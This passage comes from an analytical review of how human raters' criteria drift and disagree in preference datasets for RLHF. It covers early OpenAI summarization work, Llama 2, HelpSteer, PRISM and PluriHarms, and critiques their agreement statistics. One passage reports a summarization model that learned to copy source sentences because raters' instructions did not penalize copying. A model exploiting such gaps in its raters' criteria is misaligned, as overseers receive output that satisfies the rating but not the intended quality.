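A criterion written after seeing outputs isn't necessarily better than one written before. It may catch a mistake that nobody predicted, or it may only reflect three answers that happened to use bullet points. Szymanski and colleagues raise the possibility that people overfit their criteria to the outputs, and recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any outputs and, if the budget allows, review them afterwards. A project that keeps both versions can check which later criteria still make sense for another model's outputs.

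Studies this small can show that something happens and what it looks like, but they provide little evidence of how common it is. The nine EvalGen participants weren't a random sample, since they had answered a post about checking automatic graders. Even if they had been, five out of nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 21% to 86%. Shankar and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to settle criteria completely before grading. A study of nine people and one main task can't establish that, but it is evidence against the assumption that developers can routinely write their criteria first.

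In the later study, the researchers asked participants to refine their criteria or add new ones in the second phase, so some additions may have come from the instruction. No comparison group spent another 15 minutes thinking without seeing outputs. The rule against carb cycling plainly came from an output, but the rule that dietary changes should be sustainable might have occurred to a dietitian anyway. Neither study had people grade the same outputs again weeks later, as Kulesza and colleagues did with web pages, so the number of grades that criteria drift would reverse is unknown.

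### What raters were told in the early preference projects

Raters who compare model outputs to produce preference data usually apply someone else's criteria. The projects that established RLHF for language models between 2019 and 2023 handled those criteria in quite different ways.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), raters received only a few lines of written instructions. Under the instructions for Reddit posts, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. For story continuations, raters also learned from about 50 comparisons that the researchers had labeled, so the written instructions didn't fully define the task.

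The project first asked raters to score each output from 1 to 10, but their scores drifted during training because they adjusted to the outputs of a model that kept changing. The range-frequency rule would predict this drift, since the same summary ranks lower once the others improve. The researchers then asked raters to choose the best of several outputs instead. Like the neurologists' video rankings, such comparisons avoid a drifting scale, but they don't prevent changes in what people value.

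The short instructions also asked raters to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and the trained model came to copy whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters still preferred its summaries to those written by people. The researchers called this a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what raters judged. They suspected some raters were mainly checking for copying, because that is quick to do. They also blamed collecting labels continuously while the model trained, which meant they often noticed a fall in quality only after training finished.

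Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried to fix this. They sent comparisons out in large batches rather than continuously, and wrote the instructions only after comparing many summaries themselves and discussing disagreements with a few hired labelers. The new instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, from capturing the essence of the post down to matching its style. Much of the standard was still unwritten, because the instructions had no firm rules for trading one quality against another. Labelers were expected to learn how to make these trade-offs "through practice and feedback on our website."

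The researchers taught that part by correcting people. After some comparisons in paid training, labelers immediately learned which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Later, 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could show labelers where they disagreed. Labelers could also raise difficult cases in a chat room, at office hours or on video calls. The researchers kept the labelers who agreed well with them and dismissed the weakest performers.

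The table compares agreement about summaries of Reddit posts in the two projects. Raters chose among four summaries in 2019 and between two in 2020, so they would agree by chance 25% and 50% of the time, respectively. The corrected columns subtract chance agreement as κ does, assuming every option is equally likely.

| Pair | 2019, raw | 2019, corrected | 2020, raw | 2020, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
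| Two labelers | 46% | 0.28 | 72% | 0.44 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 38% | 0.17 | 77% | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 61% | 0.48 | 73% | 0.46 |

The researchers agreed with one another about as much in both projects, which suggests that the task had not become much easier. Labelers agreed with researchers much more often in the later project, partly because it retained people who already shared the researchers' judgment. The 77% figure also covers only one subset of comparisons, and the estimate for all the training data was 73%, or 0.46 after correction. Even so, labelers went from agreeing with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with each other to agreeing with them about as often.

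Working alone, the researchers disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons. When they discussed comparisons among themselves, their agreement reached about 95%. Discussion can evidently settle most individual cases, but the agreement rate doesn't show whether it also changed how the researchers judged the next case.

### Checking for drift during a project

Stiennon and colleagues were unusual in testing for changes in labelers' standards over time, which they called "labeler drift". Most batches included comparisons between summaries from one unchanging model and summaries written by people. If labelers began to prefer the model's summaries more or less often, their criteria had probably shifted. The preference rate stayed roughly constant, within the range expected by chance.

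That is good evidence against a large shift in one direction, but it would miss smaller or more complicated ones. If each batch contained 400 of these comparisons and labelers chose the model's summary 40% of the time, chance alone could make two batches differ by up to about seven percentage points. Labelers who started to care more about accuracy and less about style might also reverse many choices without changing the overall rate, if as many choices switched toward the model's summary as away from it. Giving the same labeler the same pair twice would reveal these reversals.

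The Llama 2 project (Touvron et al., 2023) shows why such a check is worth having. Meta collected more than a million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. Over those weeks, the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better" or were unsure about rose dramatically, while "significantly better" became less common. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's improvement, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. That is probably the main reason, but the raters might also have become harder to impress. The project was also adding new raters and longer conversations during this period. Including a fixed set of old pairs in every batch would have helped to separate these explanations.

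The categories can also change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes the data behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow written instructions. Besides ranking outputs, labelers recorded facts about each prompt, and the list of things to record changed during the project. The training prompts have a field called "ambiguous", while the test prompts instead have one called "intent unclear". Each field applied to 7.9% of the prompts in its set, but labelers might not have picked the same prompts under both names.

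In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They collected separate comparisons for the two qualities, which often conflict, so raters didn't have to weigh one against the other in a single choice. Leaving the definitions to workers avoids inconsistencies between versions of the guidelines, but if a worker's idea of "harmless" changed during labeling, there would be no written rule to compare it with and no record of when it changed.

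In the evaluation of a multilingual language model reported in *Aya Model* (2024), annotators discussed ambiguous cases in a Slack channel and wrote down their reasons for difficult decisions. The researchers say this helped keep ratings comparable across people and languages. But an answer in the channel can guide only later ratings, unless someone revisits the earlier ones. Most items had a single annotator, so comparing annotators would not have revealed any inconsistency between earlier and later ratings.

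Agreement in newer projects isn't dramatically higher. *TaP* (2025), which describes a way to generate preference data automatically, reports that its human annotators agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time. Agreement depends heavily on how similar the outputs are. Within one project, Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers' agreement with researchers ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest.

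### Keeping, discarding or redoing the old labels

When a project revises a rule partway through labeling, the easiest choice is to keep the labels already made under the old one. Stiennon and colleagues trained every reward model on all the labels they had collected by then. They also tried leaving out low-confidence labels and labels from workers who agreed less with the researchers, and neither change improved the reward model. This supports keeping imperfect labels, but it doesn't settle what to do after a rule changes, because a hesitant labeler's mistakes vary, while labels made under an old rule are all wrong in the same way about the same kind of item.

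Discarding everything labeled before the revision loses many good labels, as in the botanical-garden example. Relabeling everything keeps the whole dataset and gives every item a label under the new rule, but it means doing all the work again. That matters less when a language model does the labeling. In *TaP*, language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time. But models can misread a new rule in the same way, so high agreement doesn't prove that they applied it as intended.

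The remaining choice is to relabel only the items that the change could affect. *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions* (Lamaakal, 2026) gives a method for this when both versions of the rule are explicit. In the simplest case, a bank that flags transactions above 5,000 lowers the limit to 3,000, and only transactions between the two limits get a new label.

More complicated rules require a record of which conditions decided each label, which Lamaakal calls provenance. Suppose a project first counts a page as gardening if it is about plants and helps the reader either grow them or visit them. The project then drops the part about visiting. The method would go as follows:

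1. **Compare the rules.** The only difference is that "helps the reader visit them" no longer counts.
2. **Set aside the labels that cannot change.** A page on tax law failed the condition "about plants", so it stays "no" whatever happens to the rest of the rule. A guide to pruning roses qualified by helping people grow plants, so it stays "yes".
3. **Recheck the rest.** Software applies the new rule wherever it can. Where the rule calls for judgment, as with a botanical garden's page that includes some planting tips, people label a selection of the uncertain and typical cases.
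4. **Update the model.** The model trains on the rechecked items together with a sample of unchanged ones, which helps it to keep what it already does well.
5. **Save the version.** The project stores each rule with its records and model, in case it later returns to an earlier definition.

The second step relies on two rules of logic. If two conditions must both hold and an unchanged one is false, the answer stays "no". If either condition is enough and an unchanged one is true, the answer stays "yes". When neither rule applies, the method rechecks the item, even though its label may stay the same.

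Lamaakal tested the method on payments, census records, network traffic and scientific papers, under five kinds of rule change. The table gives averages.

| Approach | Old records rechecked | Accuracy under the new rule | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the old model alone | 0% | 82.7% | 0 s |
| Update on the most recent 20% of records | 20.0% | 88.5% | 389 s |
| Recheck a random sample | 14.7% | 88.8% | 210 s |
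| Recheck what the change could affect | 14.7% | 92.3% | 179 s |
| Relabel everything and retrain | 100% | 92.8% | 993 s |

Selective relabeling came within half a percentage point of relabeling everything, in less than a fifth of the time. If the labels that would change had been known in advance, 10.8% of the records would have needed reprocessing. Selective relabeling saves less as a revision affects more of the data, and it would save nothing if a revision affected every record.

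One of the other results is hard to interpret. Lamaakal reports that the method recovered 94.6% of the affected records and the random sample recovered 71.1%. But a random 14.7% of the records would contain only about 14.7% of the affected ones, so these percentages cannot simply be the share of affected records that each approach rechecked.

Human labels are harder to treat this way because people usually record only a "yes" or "no", without the reason. In these tests, a written rule determined every label, so software could work out the correct answer and the reason for it. The tagged groups in structured labeling tools do record some of people's reasons.

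Some of the textbook project's rules would also suit this approach. A short program could list every bracketed abbreviation the students had marked, so that the rule about abbreviations in brackets could be applied to earlier chapters. But a person would have to reread the text to apply the rule about "well-known and important examples", because nobody had recorded which examples they had considered but not marked.

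Even without recorded reasons, a project can use the direction of a revision to decide which items to recheck. A stricter rule can only turn "yes" into "no", so the project only needs to recheck the items it accepted. If the rule became looser, it would recheck the rejected items instead. For the labeler who stopped accepting botanical gardens at page 300, rereading all 300 earlier pages at five seconds each would take 25 minutes. If the labeler had accepted 90 of them, rereading only those would take seven and a half minutes. This shortcut assumes that the labeler applied the old rule correctly, since any mistakes among the rejected pages would stay in the data.

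When a project revises its written guidelines, it can record what changed and when. If it also stores the guideline version with each label, it can later find the labels made under older versions. A change in a labeler's own standard leaves no such record, so the project would have to look for it by having the labeler label some items again.

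## Disagreement in preference datasets for language models

In a typical preference dataset, several people each compare the same two answers once. If one rater picks the long answer and another the short one, they may have lasting differences in taste, or each may have settled on a standard that morning and might choose differently next week. Shvets notes that researchers who merge labels into a consensus and researchers who study disagreement both compare different people at one point in time, so neither group can distinguish these two cases.

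Suppose 70% of the labels for one pair of answers favor the longer one. Perhaps 70% of raters would choose it every time, or perhaps every rater has a 70% chance of choosing it on any given day. Asking the same raters again would show which explanation is right, but hiring more raters would not, because two raters picked at random agree 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time in either case. When asked again, raters with fixed tastes would repeat all their choices, while raters who vary from day to day would repeat 58% of them.

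Most real groups probably lie somewhere in between. If p is a rater's chance of choosing the long answer, and Var(p) is how much that chance varies across raters, then

self-consistency − agreement between raters = 2 × Var(p)

The left-hand side is the disagreement that comes from lasting differences between people. The remaining disagreement would appear even between two labels from one person, and its share of the total is

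(1 − self-consistency) / (1 − agreement between raters)

Abercrombie and colleagues tested crowdworkers whose figures were 74.2% and 66.7%, so the share is 25.8 / 33.3, or about 77%. This share includes slips and guesses, and the items were unusually difficult, so it does not apply to comparisons of model answers. Calculating the share for a preference dataset would require both figures from the same items, and most datasets report only agreement between raters.

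### Agreement before and after filtering

Agreement between labelers is often modest. In two rating tasks for *IHBench* (2026), a test of how voice assistants recover from interruptions, pairs of raters made the same choice between two options on 72% and 73% of items, with κ of 0.43 and 0.40. Labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' 2020 summarization project agreed equally often.

Reported agreement is much higher for some datasets because their makers filter the labels first. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes one such dataset, for which three to five people compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). The paper measures agreement with a weighted κ, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of the gap between two ratings, so a gap of six points counts 36 times as much as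 a gap of one.

Across all the labels, weighted κ was 0.489. The researchers then kept the three labels that were closest together for each pair, and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three spanned more than two points. That raised κ to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

Suppose five raters give a pair of answers the scores −2, −2, −1, 2 and 3. Two of them prefer the second answer, one strongly. The filter keeps only −2, −2 and −1, so the pair counts as near-perfect agreement in the final figure. The filter drops the other two scores whether those raters were careless or hold a minority view that they would repeat every time.

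Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected more than 40,000 comparisons from over 6,400 people, applied the same two filters for outliers and wide disagreements, and reported a weighted κ of 0.890. They also credit strict recruitment and quality control for this agreement. But filtering alone raised κ from 0.489 to 0.843 in the earlier dataset, so a κ near 0.9 is weak evidence of how often two people agreed before filtering.

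### What raters disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual labels in two datasets, keeping the cases where raters disagreed. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of answers with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each. Weighted κ, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

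The researchers called a pair "diverging" if raters disagreed about which answer was better, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. The researchers examined 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of disagreement. Three of the researchers then independently assigned causes to 50 new pairs from each dataset, with an agreement (κ) of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

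| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Length | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model can do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
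| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Made-up facts and other mistakes | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes rather than mistakes. The table supports part of this, since mistakes in the answers account for a minority of cases, and preferring 53 words of advice about a necklace to 356 words is not an error.

But the table describes how the two answers differ, and a difference in length can lead one person to choose differently at different times, just as it can lead two people to disagree. A rater may prefer the short answer about necklaces when in a hurry and the long one when not. Researchers would need to see a rater choose short answers across many pairs to show that the rater prefers them, and would need to ask again later to show that the preference lasts. Zhang and colleagues compared different people's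 labels for each pair and collected no repeat labels from the same person.

### The same comparison three days later

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few projects to repeat comparisons. Participants compared two answers to each of several questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. A model had written one answer with access to personal details about the participant and the other without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 51 pairs (68%).

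With only 75 comparisons, the true repeat rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 77%, and the range is wider still because the comparisons came from only ten people. Participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 changes may have been from a preference to a tie rather than reversals. Participants repeated 73.9% of the choices they had first called "much better" and 58.6% of those they had called "slightly better". The researchers kept only the "much better" comparisons for testing their models, although a difference that large between the two rates would arise by chance about one time in six.

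Even so, 68% is low for people judging answers to their own questions. In several other projects, different people agreed with each other at least as often, but those projects used different pairs, so the size of the gap between the figures is meaningless. This study can't measure agreement between raters because each participant judged answers tailored to their own life.

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when a choice they have just made is swapped. Fifty people compared pairs of model answers and then explained their choices on a second page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer labeled as the one they had selected. Participants did not object in 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 objected to none of their four.

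One participant chose an answer explaining why Lucifer has the name "morning star". After the answers were swapped, the participant praised the other one as specific and accurate, though it wrongly called Lucifer a planet. This suggests that people remember little about many of their choices, but it doesn't show that they would choose differently if they saw both answers again. Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the answer they originally chose.

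### Similar prompts in two datasets

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings used for RLHF do not reflect a real preference, and that researchers should check for one before deciding how to combine ratings. They looked for instability in two datasets collected by others, chosen because the same person had rated similar things more than once.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people hold 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but did not display the number. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100.

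To find similar prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to turn each prompt into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists by cosine similarity. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM, but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms because no one there rated the same prompt twice. They counted a pair of matching items as inconsistent if one person's scores for them differed by 15 or more points.

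| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by one person | 683 | 673 |
| Pairs at least 15 points apart | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rater's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |

The median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to more than half of the similar pairs they rated, and the median PluriHarms rater did so for more than a third. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistency is routine and not the fault of a few bad raters.

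However, a little instability is enough to produce a 15-point gap. The researchers chose that gap because it is about one standard deviation of the differences between a rater's scores. Suppose a rater's opinion never changes, but they place the slider with a standard deviation of 10 points around the intended score. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of about 14 points, and 29% of pairs would count as inconsistent. With a standard deviation of 5 points on the slider, only about 3% would. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider adds this kind of noise.

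### Different answers to the same prompt

A more serious problem with the PRISM figures is that the median rater is inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which is odd when only 19.9% of all pairs are inconsistent. An appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, instead of 683, and 54.9% of those 43,933 pairs are at least 15 points apart. The median of 56.4% fits this larger set much better. Ghafouri and colleagues do not explain why the two counts differ.

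Most of the 43,933 pairs in the larger set are probably two models' answers to the same message. PRISM has 68,371 scored answers to 27,172 messages. Every message after the first in a conversation got two answers, which leaves about 30,000 for the 8,011 opening messages, or between three and four each. Pairing the answers to each opening message gives roughly 42,000 pairs with an identical prompt. A person who gives one model 80 and another 60 isn't contradicting themselves, because the task was to tell the models apart.

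The smaller set partly shares this problem. Of its 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical answers, and in 44 of those 65 the same model had written both answers. These 44 pairs, whose scores differed by 35 points on average, are the paper's best evidence. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

It is less clear that the 44 pairs show change over time. After the opening message, PRISM displayed two answers from the same model side by side, and several of the published examples are plainly later messages, such as one thanking the model for its advice. When a model gave the same short reply twice, the participant may have scored both copies on one screen, moments apart. The three scores for the greeting must come from at least two screens, but participants finished the whole study in about 70 minutes on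 average, so even separate ratings were usually close together. Ghafouri and colleagues also don't test whether later scores tended to be higher or lower than earlier ones, which would suggest a changing standard.

The 44 pairs also do not show how often identical answers received different scores, because the researchers selected pairs whose scores differed and do not say how many identical answers received similar scores.

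### Four kinds of response

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 pairs into four types. They borrowed the idea of a non-attitude from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people's answers to some political questions had little relation to the answers they gave when asked again. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway.

| Type | What it is | Example from PRISM | Proposed treatment | Pairs |
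|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | An answer with no opinion behind it | A correct explanation of geocaching rules, scored 89 and 15 | Exclude or give less weight | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 | Ask a better question; interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A score distorted by confusion or by the task itself | A reply that only repeated the user's message, scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters | 4 |
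| Genuine preference | A real view, possibly still unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 | Use for training | 1 |

A settled view produces two similar scores, and the researchers had already removed every pair with similar scores. Finding only one genuine preference therefore doesn't mean that such preferences are rare.

The sorting also relied heavily on the content of each conversation. If the researchers could think of no reason to care about an exchange, they were likely to call the score a non-attitude. They put all 18 pairs with generic content, such as greetings, in that group, and none of the 18 pairs involving opinions, values or creative tasks. Ghafouri and colleagues take this pattern as support for the four types, but their reliance on content made the pattern likely. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference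 can produce the same scores.

Concept evolution does not clearly fit any of the four categories. Suppose a rater scores a polite greeting 100, then later decides that greetings deserve only 50 because any model can say hello. The two scores look like a non-attitude, but the rater has an opinion and has improved it. Relabeling the first greeting would fix the inconsistency without excluding a rater who was thinking about the standard.

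### Prompts that differ on purpose

The PluriHarms comparison involves prompts that are similar but never identical. Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each existing prompt, from completely benign to clearly harmful. They then chose 150 prompts, taking at most two versions of any one original. Two similar prompts may therefore differ in harmfulness, the quality that people were rating.

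Only seven pairs of prompts passed the similarity threshold, and almost everyone rated both prompts in each pair. One researcher judged that three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. In one of those four, one prompt asks how a middle school records grades, and the other asks what personal details the school keeps about its pupils.

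In 106 of the 240 cases that counted as inconsistent, the rater had noticed a real difference between the paired prompts and given the higher score to the one that the researchers themselves considered more harmful.

A closer analysis by Ghafouri and colleagues gives a lower and more credible figure. They counted a response as strongly inconsistent if two equivalent prompts received scores more than 30 points apart, or if the less harmful prompt received a score more than 15 points higher. Of the 673 cases, 78 (11.6%) met at least one of these criteria.

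A rater who scores two similar prompts differently may still have steady opinions. On average, raters gave 80 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 65 to a similar request about increasing its power output. When a whole group leans the same way, the wording is probably affecting them all, and each person's judgment may still be stable. Two prompts about finding weaknesses in software averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Some of these raters may always worry more about a request for "detailed steps", and others may always be reassured when the person asking is a student. Having them rate both prompts again would show whether they read them the same way each time.

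### Removing the least consistent raters

The paper's most striking claim is that removing the least consistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moves mean ratings by more than 13 points. For this analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of consistency. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater and theme, the researchers then calculated

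inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance for a random set of the same rater's scores

A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives similar scores to prompts on the same theme. The more consistent half of raters, with ratios below the median, gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average than the other half, and the correlation between ratio and average score was −0.65. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took a majority verdict, counting scores above 50 as "harmful". Drawing only from the more consistent half, instead of from all raters, changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11.

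Removing the less consistent raters therefore flipped 17 verdicts, or 11.3%. The published 18.6% seems to come from adding the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. The 13.19 points is the gap between the two halves, so if they are equal in size, removing one moves the overall mean by about half that, or 6.6 points. These effects are still sizeable for a dataset meant to define what counts as harmful.

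The removed raters were not necessarily inconsistent. Suppose one set of prompts is about self-harm and another is about finance, and each is half mild and half severe. A rater who scores by topic gives every self-harm prompt 90 and every finance prompt 10, so the ratio is 0. A second rater, who scores by severity, gives every severe prompt 90 and every mild one 10. The second rater's scores vary as much within a theme as overall, so the ratio is about 1, which the researchers read as a sign of weak or absent preferences. Yet both raters might repeat every score exactly a month later. The second rater is also responding to differences that PluriHarms was built to measure, since its prompts deliberately vary in severity within a subject.

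Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention alone doesn't explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who passed attention checks and varies with wording and content. They also argue against relying on a better statistical model to absorb the noise, because a score with no opinion behind it needs different treatment from one that depends on how the question was put. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither addresses different answers in PRISM or a ratio that penalises attention to severity. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in other datasets, or whether filtering by their measures improves a reward model.

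### Keeping disagreement or checking it first

Many researchers share Plank's objection to majority votes. They believe projects should keep disagreement that reflects people's values, a position known as pluralism. A dataset that keeps each person's labels would let developers show where people disagree, or adapt a model to different users. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces a dataset for this purpose, in which at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

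Pluralists have evidence that the disagreement has a pattern. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of online toxicity rated prompts as more harmful, while more educated people gave lower ratings. Pure noise would not follow people's backgrounds. But personal traits explained only 2.3% of the variance in ratings, or 6.9% when combinations of traits were included, compared with 27.3% for features of the prompts. The rest of the disagreement isn't necessarily instability, because people can have lasting differences that no questionnaire covers.

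A case study in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports the pluralists more directly. It separates the effects of item difficulty, each rater's general strictness, and patterns in which raters agree with each other. Raters' steady individual tendencies and these patterns of agreement together explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did. A tendency that persists across many items is not just a series of careless mistakes, although a rater could be strict throughout one job and lenient in the next.

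Ghafouri and colleagues reply that keeping someone's preference presupposes that they have one. If a developer adapts a model to a rater who would choose differently next week, the model learns a choice the rater made by chance. Collecting more people's opinions doesn't answer this objection. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark about advertising in chatbot answers, reports that two random halves of its data gave nearly identical overall preferences, with reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966. Both imaginary groups from the start of this section would also produce matching halves, since about 70% of each half would favor the long answer whether or not any individual had a fixed taste.

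If a developer wants one answer that most people will like on most occasions, a 70–30 split is useful whatever its source. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that someone who chooses an answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth learning. But a developer who wants to give different people different answers, or to claim that a society is divided over a question, needs to know the source of the split.

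Disagreement may also have a third cause, besides noise and a clash of values. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) points out that a rater may consistently regard several responses as acceptable. If forced to choose one, the rater may pick differently each time without any change in standard. HelpSteer2-Preference had no option for two equally good answers, because its makers wanted raters to look harder for differences. A rater who finds two answers equally good would therefore repeat the same choice only about half the time.

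Repeating some items would separate many of these cases. For ordinary projects, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. Adding 500 repeats to 10,000 ratings at $0.50 each would cost $250. Those 500 repeats are enough to estimate consistency across a dataset, but each person has too few to be judged individually. A rater who makes the same choice on 15 of 20 repeated items could have a true consistency rate from about 53% to 89%. If a second person also judged the repeated items, the project could work out how much of its disagreement comes from lasting differences between raters.

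*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers tying raters' pay to how often their two labels for the same item match. This might discourage careless work, but it would also pay people to stick to their first standard after they had found a better one.

### A steady misreading of "helpful"

Suppose a student tells a chatbot about a failed exam, and raters compare two answers. One explains how to revise for the resit, and the other offers comfort. The people running the project want raters to choose the more informative answer, but they wrote only "more helpful" in the instructions. One rater takes that to mean more emotionally supportive and chooses the comforting answer.

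A week later the rater sees the same pair and chooses the comforting answer again. The rater makes the same choice after the project swaps the order of the answers, and again after it replaces "helpful" with "useful". Each check compares the rater's judgment with another judgment by the same rater. The misreading affects both equally, so the checks don't reveal it. The rater scores 100% on consistency while judging something other than what the project asked about. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency checks cannot detect this.

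Comparing raters can reveal a misreading only if they read the word differently. If most of them take "helpful" to mean supportive, they will agree, and the few who read it as intended will look like outliers. If only one rater takes it to mean supportive, the disagreement looks like a difference in values, which a pluralist might want to preserve, though the rater may agree with everyone else about what a failing student needs and have misunderstood only the question. In that case, clearer instructions would remove the disagreement, while adapting a model to the rater would build in the misunderstanding.

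Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other tools for finding such cases. One, called differential item functioning, compares groups of raters who give similar scores overall and looks for items on which they differ. If two groups agreed about factual questions but disagreed whenever a user was upset, they might be interpreting "helpful" differently. Researchers can then interview raters from each group to find out what they thought the word meant.

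Written reasons are a cheaper way to learn how raters interpret the question. HelpSteer3-Preference asked raters to justify each choice in one or two sentences, and a rater who keeps writing that an answer was kind suggests that they read the question as partly about kindness. Reasons are imperfect evidence, though, since many of Wu's participants readily justified choices they had never made.

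## What a changing standard does to the trained model

Random mistakes in the labels often do little harm to a trained model. Suppose a labeler has a fixed idea of gardening but presses the wrong key on 10% of pages. Of 100 guides to pruning roses, about 90 get the label "gardening", and a learning algorithm that groups these guides together will still predict "gardening". With more pages, the correct label is even more likely to be in the majority.

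A change in the labeler's standard doesn't average out in this way. The labeler who stopped accepting botanical gardens at page 300 of 1,000 left about six of them marked "gardening" and fourteen marked "not gardening". A model that can't tell the twenty apart will reject botanical gardens, which matches the labeler's current rule. If the labeler had changed their mind at page 700, the counts would be reversed and the same algorithm would accept botanical gardens, because the model learns whichever rule the labeler followed for longer. One-sided errors pass into models in other settings too. Networks that Epping and colleagues trained on labels biased by the rarity of targets largely reproduced that bias.

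### More labels for each item

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when it pays to have several people label the same item. If each of 2N + 1 labelers is right with probability p, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

q = Σ C(2N + 1, i) × p^(2N + 1 − i) × (1 − p)^i, summed from i = 0 to N

Here i is the number of labelers who are wrong, and C(2N + 1, i) is the number of ways to choose them. When p is below one half, adding labelers makes the result worse, as happened with the rare blast cells.

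For botanical gardens, p, the chance that a labeler gives the correct label, can fall below one half even when the labelers are careful. Suppose the final rule excludes botanical gardens, but under the earlier rule each labeler had only a 10% chance of rejecting one. Under the final rule, p is 0.1 for the botanical garden pages labeled earlier, so a majority vote gives the correct label 2.8% of the time with three labelers and 0.9% with five. The same labelers may be right on 95% of all pages, so their average accuracy would not reveal the problem.

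To test the effect on trained models, Sheng and colleagues took twelve datasets with known labels, hid those labels, and generated new ones that were correct with probability p. At p = 0.6, the models averaged 73.7% accuracy when the extra labels were spread evenly. Accuracy rose to 79.5% when the extra labels were concentrated on items that were uncertain according to both the existing labels and a set of trained models.

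Under these assumptions, 600 "yes" labels and 400 "no" labels for one item leave little doubt that the answer is "yes", since labelers who are right 60% of the time would produce about that split. But if the 600 "yes" labels came from an old rule and the 400 "no" labels from a new one, the current answer would be "no". Sheng and colleagues don't claim to cover this case. They leave correlated errors and inherently uncertain labels for later work.

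### Filtering out suspicious labels

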